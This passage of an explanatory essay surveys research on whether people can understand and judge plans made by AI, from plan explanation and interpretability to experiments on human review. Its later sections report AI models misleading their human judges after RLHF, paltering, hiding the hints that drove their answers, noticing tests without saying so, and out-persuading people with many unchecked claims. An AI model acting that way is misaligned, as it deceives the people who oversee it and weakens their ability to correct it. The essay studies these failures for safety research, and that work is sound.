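and a tool AI could search for the explanation worth the most.

The rule would have to work in every field the AI plans in. An exam on bus timetables doesn't measure how well someone understands a protein, and nobody knows whether 80 percent on one exam shows as much understanding as 80 percent on another. Designers could write separate rules for the most common kinds of plan, but those rules may not cover the most valuable plans.

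The rule would also have to depend on the listener. From the sentence "The queue on Bridge Street will spill back through the junction", a traffic engineer may learn most of what matters about a plan, while a councillor may learn nothing. So the AI needs some idea of what each person already believes.

It must also distinguish understanding from conviction. Suppose the plan drops the last night bus, but a councillor thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it keeps the bus. After reading a confident summary, the councillor raises that estimate to 95 percent. A common measure of error is the square of the difference between the estimated probability and the true value, which is 0 here because the plan drops the bus. The councillor's error has risen from 0.36 to 0.90, so this should count as a loss of understanding, even though the councillor would report understanding the plan better.

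Any explanation short enough to read leaves out nearly everything, so the rule has to rank explanations by what they omit. One way to do this is to look at the decisions they lead to. If V(all) is the value of the decision the council would make if it knew everything about the plan, and V(e) is the value of the decision it makes after explanation e, the shortfall is

V(all) − V(e)

An explanation can safely leave out the length of the kerbs, because nobody's vote depends on it, but leaving out slower ambulances matters a great deal if it changes the vote. Adding a true fact can even make an explanation worse, because a council that would have narrowly rejected a harmful plan may approve it after hearing about one more real benefit.

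Both calculations need facts that nobody has yet. Scoring the councillor's forecast requires knowing what will happen to the night bus, and working out V(all) requires knowing everything the plan will do. So people must also be able to measure understanding with the rule without already knowing the answer, or the rule will apply only to plans they can already assess. This is hard to reconcile with the demand about conviction, because understanding differs from mere conviction largely in whether the person is right.

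### A robot takes the long way round

Researchers in automated planning have come closest to writing down such a rule. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats an explanation as a correction to the listener's picture of the situation.

For example, a hospital robot carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. The main corridor takes two minutes and the route around the courtyard takes five. A nurse sees the robot head for the courtyard and wonders why, because the nurse doesn't know that a fallen ceiling panel is blocking the corridor. Once the robot reports the panel, the nurse can also see that the courtyard is the quickest route and needs no further explanation.

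In the formal version, the robot has a model Mᴿ and the person has a model Mᴴ. Each model lists the facts at the start, the goal, and the requirements, effects and cost of every action. C(π, M) is what the plan π costs according to model M, and C\*(M) is the cost of the best plan in that model. The robot's plan is the best one in its own model. A complete explanation is a set of corrections that turns Mᴴ into a new model M′ in which

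C(π, M′) = C\*(M′)

Every correction must agree with Mᴿ, and the robot looks for the smallest set that works.

Suppose there is also a four-minute route that uses a lift, but the lift is broken. At first the nurse thinks the best route takes two minutes, so the robot's plan looks three minutes too long. After hearing about the corridor, the nurse expects the robot to take the lift, and the plan looks one minute too long. After hearing about the lift as well, the nurse sees that the plan is the best available. The smallest complete explanation therefore contains two corrections. If the robot also knows that the canteen has moved, it can leave that out of the explanation.

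This ranks partial explanations precisely for a particular listener, which most accounts of understanding don't do. It can also save a lot of reading. In one set of block-stacking test problems, the two models differed in ten places, but two or three corrections were enough.

The shortest explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of the Fetch, a real robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives anywhere. Someone who learns only that the arm must be tucked will find the robot's plan sensible. If they later learn that the torso must be down too, the plan will seem to be missing a step, because they don't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation that still holds whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. For the stacking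 problems, this kind of explanation needed three to five corrections.

In one stacking problem, finding the right corrections took 18 seconds when the models differed in three places and nearly two hours when they differed in ten. Chakraborti and colleagues made the "human" models by deleting random parts of the robot's, so these tests measured the search and not whether anyone understood the result.

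The definition also assumes that the robot's model is correct. If a faulty sensor has falsely detected the ceiling panel, the robot's report will replace the nurse's correct belief with a false one, and the explanation will still count as complete. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for the nurse to argue back, but the nurse can do this only with some reason to doubt the sensor. Deliberate falsehoods are a separate problem. A false claim that robots may now travel only through the courtyard would explain the plan as well as both true corrections together, so a search for the shortest explanation would choose it. The requirement that every correction agree with the robot's model rules this out. Chakraborti and colleagues note that a planner without this requirement could deceive people.

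A person may know everything the AI knows about the situation and still be unable to follow its plan. A chess player who knows the rules, the position and the aim of the game has the same model as Deep Blue, so the smallest set of corrections is empty. By this definition, Deep Blue's pawn move needs no explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the person can plan as well as the program can. That is reasonable for a nurse comparing three routes, but people want a tool AI mostly for problems where the program plans better than they do.

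### Plans that show where they are going

A planner can also leave people's beliefs alone and choose a plan that is easier to read. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) call a plan *legible* if someone watching it can easily tell which goal it serves. They suppose that the observer expects efficiency. For each possible goal g, let

R(g) = cost of the cheapest plan for g / cost of the cheapest plan for g that includes the steps seen so far

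If the observer initially considers all goals equally likely, the probability of each goal is proportional to exp(R(g)/τ). A small τ means the observer strongly favours efficient interpretations.

Suppose a robot is heading for one of two rooms, each ten steps away. If it sets off straight between them, it can still reach either in ten steps, and the observer gives each room 50 percent. If it swings left at once, the shortest route that includes the swing takes 11 steps to the left room and 16 to the right one. With τ = 0.1, the observer now gives the left room about 94 percent, so the robot has made its goal clear by taking one extra step.

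Persiani and Hellström measured this trade-off on nine standard kinds of planning problem. On average, the plan their method chose from 200 candidates scored 1.54 times as high for legibility as the most efficient plan, but was more than twice as long. When they penalised length, the chosen plan scored 1.16 times as high and was 36 percent longer. The added length varied a lot between problems, and some block-stacking plans became six times as long because the program added loops of pointless moves. The observers were programs, and Persiani and Hellström left tests with people for later work.

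Legibility is useful to someone working beside a robot, but a council that already knows what its transport plan is for needs to know what else the plan will do. The method also assumes that every plan has exactly one valid description in the observer's terms, so it leaves out cases where the AI and the observer represent the situation too differently.

### What philosophers mean by understanding

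Philosophers have more to say about what the listener should end up with. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, distinguishes three kinds of understanding, each of which would give a tool AI a different aim:

| Kind | What it is, roughly | What the AI would aim at |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory | Grasping a correct explanation | Councillors who can say why closing Mill Street shortens the commute |
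| Objectual | Grasping enough of the connections that unify a subject | Councillors who see how streets, buses and signals affect each other |
| Pragmatic | Being able to do something | Engineers who can run the plan, notice trouble and fix it |

To provide explanatory understanding, the AI would have to choose among many correct explanations. The commute may get shorter both because fewer cars turn across oncoming traffic and because the council voted for the plan. One promising test is whether a person can answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A councillor who knows about the turning cars can say what will happen if a new supermarket brings them back. The same sort of question can be asked about proteins and taxes.

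Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, show why a good exam score can't settle whether a person or machine understands something. Their example is about machines but works just as well for people. One system predicts how far an object falls by looking up past observations in a table. Another uses the formula d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance. On one test, the table gets 83 percent right and the formula 76 percent. A scientist who thinks understanding consists of performance will prefer the table, but one who thinks performance is only evidence of understanding may prefer the formula, because it captures how distance depends on time. If nobody has recorded a fall of seven and a half seconds, the table has no answer, while the formula gives about 276 metres.

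A program that trains councillors to pass an exam could have them memorize a table of answers rather than learn the formula. To reward it for teaching the formula, designers would have to specify what the councillors' mental picture should contain, so they would again need someone who already understands the plan.

Objectual understanding comes in degrees, so it suits the need to rank partial explanations. A person who sees twelve of the connections between streets and buses may understand more than one who sees five, but perhaps not if the five include the link between Mill Street and Bridge Street. The ranking therefore has to account for how much each connection matters. It also can't simply penalise every falsehood, because physics teachers use false idealisations such as frictionless planes, and philosophers disagree about whether the false part contributes to the understanding these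 produce.

Stuart argues that pragmatic understanding consists of skills, which are abilities that people learn by effort and can control. His examples include experts who can spot tumours in X-rays, and who understand the images to some extent even if they can't set out a method for reading them. To help people gain this kind of understanding, an AI would act more as a trainer than as a writer of reports. It could build their skills with exercises, much as researchers have taught grandmasters ideas from a chess engine.

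Skill is also easier to observe than a mental picture, because we can check whether an engineer reopens the blocked junction in time. Experts who read X-rays can learn from patients whose diagnoses were later confirmed by tests, but nobody has such cases for an unprecedented plan. A simulator can supply practice cases, though the engineers will also learn its mistakes.

Chen and colleagues don't choose one account of understanding, because people may use the word for several things that don't always occur together. That is a sensible way to organise research, but it gives the designer of a tool AI no single quantity to maximise. A council probably wants some of each kind of understanding, in amounts that depend on whether it is about to vote on the plan, carry it out or defend it to the residents of Mill Street.

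### Translating between two pictures of the world

The nurse understood the robot because both had the concepts of a corridor and a blockage. Chakraborti and colleagues ensured that concepts were shared by assuming that the program has the person's model and that both models use PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. They acknowledged that a real program would have to learn the person's model, which might take a different form from its own or be more or less detailed.

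Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (*Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, 2024) stress that explanation needs a shared vocabulary, and that many modern AI systems develop internal representations that may not translate into human terms. One remedy they mention is for the machine to learn to translate its reasons into an agreed vocabulary.

In a simple case, it is clear what the translation would have to do. Christiano and colleagues imagine that the vault's owner thinks of the diamond as being either inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The AI instead records what is at each point (x, y, z) in space. A translator can search these points for the diamond, then check which of the owner's three descriptions fits its location.

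This works because the AI's records contain something that corresponds to a diamond. If they contain only unnamed quantities, someone first has to find out which combination of them, if any, corresponds to "the diamond is in the vault". Christiano and colleagues call this *ontology identification*. An ontology is the set of things that a picture of the world contains.

Solving this would be very valuable, because the owner wouldn't need to understand the AI's plan. If the owner asked whether the camera shows what is really in the room, an honest "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if the owner never learned how the tampering worked. The council could likewise ask whether any ambulance will arrive later than it does now, though it would still have to think of that question.

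Christiano described the underlying problem in 2020 as one of *inaccessible information*. People can access a fact if they can check it, or if the simplest program that predicts checkable facts also reports it. They can check what Alice will say tomorrow, for example, but not what she is thinking. A program may need to represent her thoughts in detail to predict her words, yet contain nothing that reports those thoughts.

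A reply to Christiano described an imaginary world with machine learning but no Newton. People there could train a program to predict where the planets will be, and it would probably come to represent something like the law of gravity. But they couldn't work out the law by looking at the program's millions of numbers. If they rewarded the program for adding a short, plausible explanation, it would give one that sounded plausible to people who had never heard of gravity.

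In 2020 Christiano worried about something like the human simulator, a program that gives whatever answer its trainers will score highest. A program that already predicts people well needs little extra machinery to do this, whereas reporting Alice's thoughts requires a translator. But simulating the trainers may take more computation for each answer, because the program first works out what is true and then what to say. Developers might therefore be able to encourage honesty by favouring programs that use less computation per answer, though they might also lose some of the program's abilities. Christiano called the whole argument informal and thought a solution might exploit one of its gaps.

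The council could try to avoid the problem by caring only about what it can check, such as travel times and passenger numbers. Christiano compared this to running a company entirely on experiments with easily measured results. Such a company would erode whatever it couldn't measure, including its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code.

### Honest answers about hidden things

Christiano and colleagues published their work on the vault in December 2021, hoping that within a year they would either be well on the way to a solution or know clearly why the problem was hard. Nearly five years later, researchers have no general solution, but they do have a precise account of one reason the problem is hard.

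Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Developers can directly mark its answers right or wrong only when they are about things the developers observe, and nobody records sunshine. Under this marking, an AI that gives its honest best guess does as well as one that gives whatever the developers would accept, as with the vault's two reporters.

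The difference appears when conditions change. Suppose the wind gauge jams at zero and the markers keep using it. An honest AI that knows about the fault will estimate the wind from the other measurements, while one that has learned to satisfy the markers will report no wind.

Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about an AI's behaviour can guarantee that the AI will be honest, even if all the feedback is correct. The result also covers systems that aren't agents, including Bengio's Scientist AI, so removing an AI's goals doesn't avoid the problem. But the proof rules out only a guarantee, so training might still produce honest systems nearly every time. The paper also identifies circumstances in which correct feedback does give an AI an incentive to answer honestly.

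Better instruments sometimes reveal hidden facts. Astronomers used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where Neptune must be, and in 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found it about one degree from the predicted position. Developers could similarly install a sunshine recorder and then grade those answers. However, there will probably always be important facts that no instrument can show, such as a plan's effects over the next twenty years.

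Experiments give some grounds for optimism. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises evidence that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that larger models do this better. Researchers have also found directions in a model's activations that track whether a statement is true, without telling the model which statements were true. One method looks for a direction that gives a statement and its denial probabilities that add up to one. The beliefs of a consistent but mistaken person would also pass this test, so passing it doesn't show whose opinion the researchers have found.

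*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes to use this hidden knowledge by training a model under many labelled levels of oversight, then asking it to behave as it would for an ideal overseer. Ideally, the model will have learned what better oversight would approve and can extend the pattern beyond any oversight its trainers could provide. But if the training depends only on behaviour, the theorem applies too, and the model may have learned only how the real overseers differ.

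### Reading the AI's internal activity

The theorem does not rule out methods that examine more than behaviour. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a network. If they could identify an AI's reasons there, people would depend less on what the AI reports.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, using their system for turning activations into text. The texts pointed to cases in which the model's activity indicated that it was being tested but its answers never mentioned this. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. This is a modest example of what the vault's owner wants to learn, which is a fact that the AI represents but doesn't report.

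Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts from the middle layers of a network. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages many of these tables to estimate which words the activity at a given layer makes the model more likely to produce. If a model is asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the lens might show "spider" before the model answers "eight". In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that groups similar activations and gives little weight to the groups that produce poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

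People can read the output of both tools because it is in ordinary words. But if a network uses a concept that people have no word for, the nearest words may be misleading.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how often this will happen. A well-known neuron in an early image network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks with too few neurons pack unrelated concepts together and must be untangled before anyone can study them. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the real causes were mostly ordinary flaws in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. After later improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

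Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and extends it to most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If it is right, networks use more of the concepts people use than many researchers feared. But understanding every neuron wouldn't be enough to understand a plan, just as knowing every street wouldn't be enough to explain the traffic. The few neurons that nobody can interpret may also be the ones that produce a plan people couldn't have found.

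The largest teams have stopped making a complete explanation their main aim. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could directly help solve. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. It had long aimed to break networks into understandable components and describe how these produce behaviour. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

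This is urgent partly because models are putting less of their reasoning into writing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A council that reads an AI's reasoning may therefore see a shrinking share of it.

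Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. A council could use such a monitor to decide what to investigate. If it found signs of delayed ambulances in the AI's internal activity that the AI's report didn't mention, engineers could look into them with little effort. But finding no such signs would be a poor reason on its own to approve the plan.

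## How well do people judge AI plans and explanations in experiments?

Even if a monitor finds something suspicious, a person still has to read the plan and decide whether it goes ahead. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which people judge an AI's advice, answers or arguments, but few of these involve plans. The experiment closest to the council's situation uses basketball scores and trivia.

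### Which plan would help more?

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, had 126 people solve 300 questions with plans written by language models. The questions needed either several steps of arithmetic or several web searches, for example to find the country that invented the sport the Auckland Aces play. For each question, people first picked which of two plans they expected to help them more. They then received one of the two at random and had three minutes to answer the question with it.

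Because of the random assignment, the researchers could compare the plans people liked with the plans that worked. A skilled person may do well with a bad plan, so they separated the two with a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question when the person uses that plan, and γ is how sharply the question separates more skilled people from less skilled ones. If γ is 1, someone with a skill of 1 has a 73 percent chance of success at difficulty 0 and a 50 percent chance at difficulty 1. The plan with the lower β is more helpful. The researchers also considered how long people took.

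The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52 percent of the arithmetic questions and 56 percent of the trivia questions. Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. People also did about equally well with the plan they had picked and with the other one, so they weren't choosing what suited them personally. OpenAI's GPT-4o was only slightly better at predicting which plan would help people, with 59 percent on arithmetic and 56 percent on trivia.

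People tended to like short plans, and for trivia they also liked plans that repeated words from the question. Overall, neither preference was a good guide to which plans helped people answer correctly. In one question, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, making four free throws and five two-point shots in each game, and people must work out how many three-pointers she averages per game. One plan subtracts all the points from free throws and two-point shots from 345 and divides at the end. The other starts with 345/15 = 23 points a game, subtracts 4 + 10, and divides the remaining 9 points by 3 to get three three-pointers. Most people preferred the first plan, perhaps because teachers often recommend adding up before dividing. Only 30 percent of those who used it got the answer right at the first attempt, while everyone who used the second plan did. Each plan had only about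 seven users on average, so this one example is weak evidence, but the overall result is based on 4,388 attempts.

People who followed one of the plans were faster and more accurate than people who chose to write their own. When Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failures with the least helpful plans, they found that most came from carrying out a correct step badly. The task therefore differs from the council's, because a person choosing a plan for an arithmetic problem has to predict their own slips, while a councillor has to predict what a plan will do to other people. The experiment is stronger evidence about training, where developers who reward an AI for plans that people prefer on sight give it very little information about which plans work.

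### When the AI is better than its reviewer

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI combinations, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, which is the arrangement in tool AI. To compare different tasks, they used a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly

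g = (average score of person and AI together − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). The second figure is an average, and the result depended on which was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, having a person make the final decision lowered performance (g = −0.54).

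Two tasks from the same experiment illustrate the difference. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time. In the other, people classified pictures of birds. They were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, while the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

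A rough calculation for the hotel reviews shows how hard it is to beat the AI. If people's mistakes and the AI's were independent, the two would disagree on 48 percent of the reviews, and the AI would be right in 69 percent of those disagreements. To beat the AI, people would have to side with the right answer in more than 69 percent of them. Their actual score implies that they did so in about 60 percent.

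This is a problem for tool AI, which is most useful when the AI plans better than people do. However, the experiments measured only how well people did the assigned task. A council also reviews a plan to catch what the AI's score left out, and a reviewer who slightly lowers the average quality of plans may still be worth having if they stop one disaster.

The loss might also have been limited to older systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, points out that it disappears if the analysis covers only studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found it again in experiments with generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53), this time across 420 papers. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35,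 or −0.20 without the outliers). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong. The results also varied widely between experiments.

In the 2024 analysis, it made no significant difference whether the AI explained its advice. In the analysis of newer experiments, people gained more from AI advice, compared with working alone, when the AI explained it, though the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways too.

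Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a reason why explanations so often failed to help. In a typical experiment from the 2024 analysis, people judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never found out which of their answers were right. They had no chance to learn when to believe the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any conditions in which people did find out. Berger and colleagues compared these with the rest:

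| What people received | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| Explanations and the right answers afterwards | g = 0.30 |
| Explanations only | g = −0.31 |

The positive figure comes from 24 comparisons and is too uncertain to rule out a small loss. No study randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so something else may explain the difference. Still, it is plausible that feedback helps. That would help a council using AI to plan bus timetables, because it learns within weeks whether the AI's reasons were sound. With a twenty-year plan, the councillors may retire before they get any feedback.

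Another way to avoid the loss is to ask people to judge only part of the work. In the newer analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on 32 people, half of whom planned a multi-day trip within a budget. The AI led the planning and asked the person about preferences and trade-offs, such as cost against comfort. People did better this way than when they led and used the AI as a tool, and those planning trips found the work less demanding. The study was small, but asking is an obvious way for an AI to learn about needs such as a stop at the pharmacy. This approach doesn't settle who should judge the finished plan.

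### Training that wins approval

In all these experiments, people's judgments of the AI's advice had no effect on the advice itself. Developers, however, use people's ratings to train language models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this training affects the people who judge the models' answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to earn high scores from a program that predicts people's ratings.

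In one task, people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could read the passage, along with the model's answer and its argument. In the other, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests of their own. The researchers already knew the right answers. They compared people's verdicts on a model's work before and after the training, and used two different scoring programs for the reading task:

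| Task | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong verdicts before training | Wrong verdicts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, scored by ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, scored by general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers hardly became more accurate. With the first scoring program, people's verdicts ended up less accurate than chance, and they approved 65 percent of wrong answers, up from 41 percent. In the numerical model of a reviewer, this is a rise in b, the share of bad plans that pass.

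The reading model had learned to select or invent evidence and build consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the tests its judges were likely to try. The judges wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average, nearly all simple. The researchers had imitated this in training by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests, so the programming result partly reflects a reward they knew to be weak. The models were also small, well behind today's, and the judges were in a hurry. But the researchers had used a standard training method and had not told the models to mislead anyone.

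*Machine Bullshit* (2025) extends this to language that misleads without being plainly false. After similar training, more than 80 percent of a model's answers got the top rating, an increase of 48 percent. On one of three sets of test questions, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. For example, a report on the transport plan would be paltering if it stated that evening buses will run more often but left out that the last one leaves at eleven, and a councillor who checked every sentence would find nothing wrong.

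Training can also make answers easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A strong model wrote solutions and a much weaker model judged them. In an honest role, the strong model earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the weaker model, and in a dishonest role, for wrong solutions that convinced it. The researchers then retrained the weaker model on both kinds of solution and repeated the process. Over several rounds, people with little time became better at judging the honest role's solutions but worse at judging the dishonest role's, so the method also had the side effect of training a model to deceive people more effectively.

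The honest model also solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. The method depends on knowing the right answers, since otherwise nobody could show the weaker model which solutions were wrong.

### The note slipped into the exam

Even a clear explanation can mislead people if it doesn't give the AI's real reasons. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, disclosed what had influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. In cases where the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the models weren't omitting it for brevity.

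In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99 percent of the time, but in most versions of the test their explanations mentioned using the hints less than 2 percent of the time. For example, a model asked what increases the risk of cancer might see a hint pointing to fish and write a long argument that fish is the correct answer, leaving the reader with a false belief about fish and unaware that it came from the hint.

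The models could answer these questions without writing anything down, and Anthropic suggests that harder problems may force a model to reveal more of its real reasoning. Later results are mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which reasoning models were much more open about hints than models that answer directly. In another study, which used 445 logic puzzles, R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. Newer Claude models follow wrong hints less often than older ones. The percentages also depend on which marker, usually another AI, decides what counts as an admission. A recent model found far more admissions in R1's reasoning than an older model found in the same text.

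A plan can be good even if the AI's explanation omits a hint that influenced it. Suppose the transport AI recommends closing Mill Street mainly because a consultant's memo in its data recommended it, but the AI's explanation gives only valid reasons about turning traffic. The council can check those reasons and may be right to close the street. But it would be wrong to assume that the AI would have detected a problem with the traffic, because the AI was mainly following the memo.

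### Thirty-seven claims in a conversation

An AI that explains its plan well may also be good at persuading people to accept a bad one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of leading AI models and people in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions by about 14 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours.

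The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters. The limit cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

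People were also bad at noticing false claims. Their feeling that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05). Their feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to false claims as to true ones.

Persuasion also affected donations. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

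When the researchers asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline helps in a debate that goes on for years, but a council votes once, often soon after reading the report. The participants were also strangers in a paid survey, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them. An AI that only had to rank plans by their results would have less reason to persuade anyone. Still, a council could take a simple precaution by asking for a short report and reading it slowly, though a short report will leave more out.

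### What the grandmasters learned

After the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters then wrote longer messages with more facts, but they didn't become significantly more persuasive. They could see what the AI was doing but couldn't type fast enough to do the same.

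Chess players have had more success learning from an AI. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any person by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for strategic ideas that were missing from human games. To check that an idea could be taught, they kept it only if a weaker version of the program could learn it from example positions. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that used these ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tried to solve new ones. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

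Four players are too few to show how well this would work in general, and practice alone may have helped them. But this is one of the few experiments in which a machine's knowledge went beyond that of the world's best experts and the experts learned some of it. The players worked it out from good examples, without anyone first having to define understanding, as Stuart's account of understanding as a skill would suggest. Their decades of study also made them some of the people best prepared to learn. A councillor with one evening to read a transport plan is in a weaker position, and so is anyone in a field that has no experts yet.

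### Judging research proposals

People who can't judge a plan well by themselves might ask another AI to help. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Each proposal is a plan that names a problem and lays out the steps of a study. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

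Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. After a discussion, agreement rose to 68 percent among judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about. Some of the original disagreements were about how well a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the text. This is encouraging for councils, since an hour's conversation with a colleague takes little effort, although these experts still disagreed about a third of the time even when they felt strongly confident.

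For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and most models were close to 50 percent. Some changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

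Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The gap between the typical model and the experts is too large to be explained by sampling error. A council shouldn't yet rely on an AI to choose which of two research programmes to fund.

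*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with papers that people published in the same fields in 2026. Six language models wrote the proposals after reading research published up to 2025. Experts who didn't know which work was the AI's rated it lower, but the gap was smallest for presentation and largest for the chance of success. A reviewer who judges a proposal partly by how well it is written will therefore tend to overrate the AI's.

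### Who knows the right answer?

Researchers usually need to know the right answers to score people's judgements, so they tend to choose problems that somebody has already solved. They then make the problems hard by giving the judges fewer resources, such as time, than the solver had. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the judges had three minutes, while the people who established the correct answers had no time limit. A council that judged an AI's plan in too little time could correct most of its mistakes by spending another hour on them, but not if nobody could understand the plan, however long they studied it.

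The experiments could underestimate how well people would review a real plan, because real reviewers can take months, consult colleagues, run trials and learn from earlier plans, and hardly any of the judges could do all of that. But they could also overestimate it, because the judges were dealing with stories, hotel reviews and arithmetic, which they could have understood completely.

Participants also had plenty of mistakes to find. Someone who judges 30 hotel reviews with an AI that is right 73 percent of the time will see about eight wrong answers. If only one plan in a hundred is bad, a reviewer may approve plans for years without seeing a bad one. Passi and Singh, who have studied how scientists in a biology laboratory evaluate AI agents, argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent and rare failures are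 harder to notice. An experiment that lasts an afternoon is too short to reproduce these effects.

When researchers have no correct answer to check against, they have to measure something else. Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in people's opinions, which don't show whether those opinions improved. Baig and colleagues measured agreement with experts, so an AI that judged research better than the experts would lose marks whenever it was right and they were wrong.

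Some developers reduce their reliance on human judgment by choosing tasks with results that can be measured. Anthropic has AI agents search for ways to fix one fault in a model at a time, and considers this comparatively safe to automate because the fixes are tested against an objective benchmark instead of being judged by fallible people. A transport plan can't be tested this way until people have lived with it.

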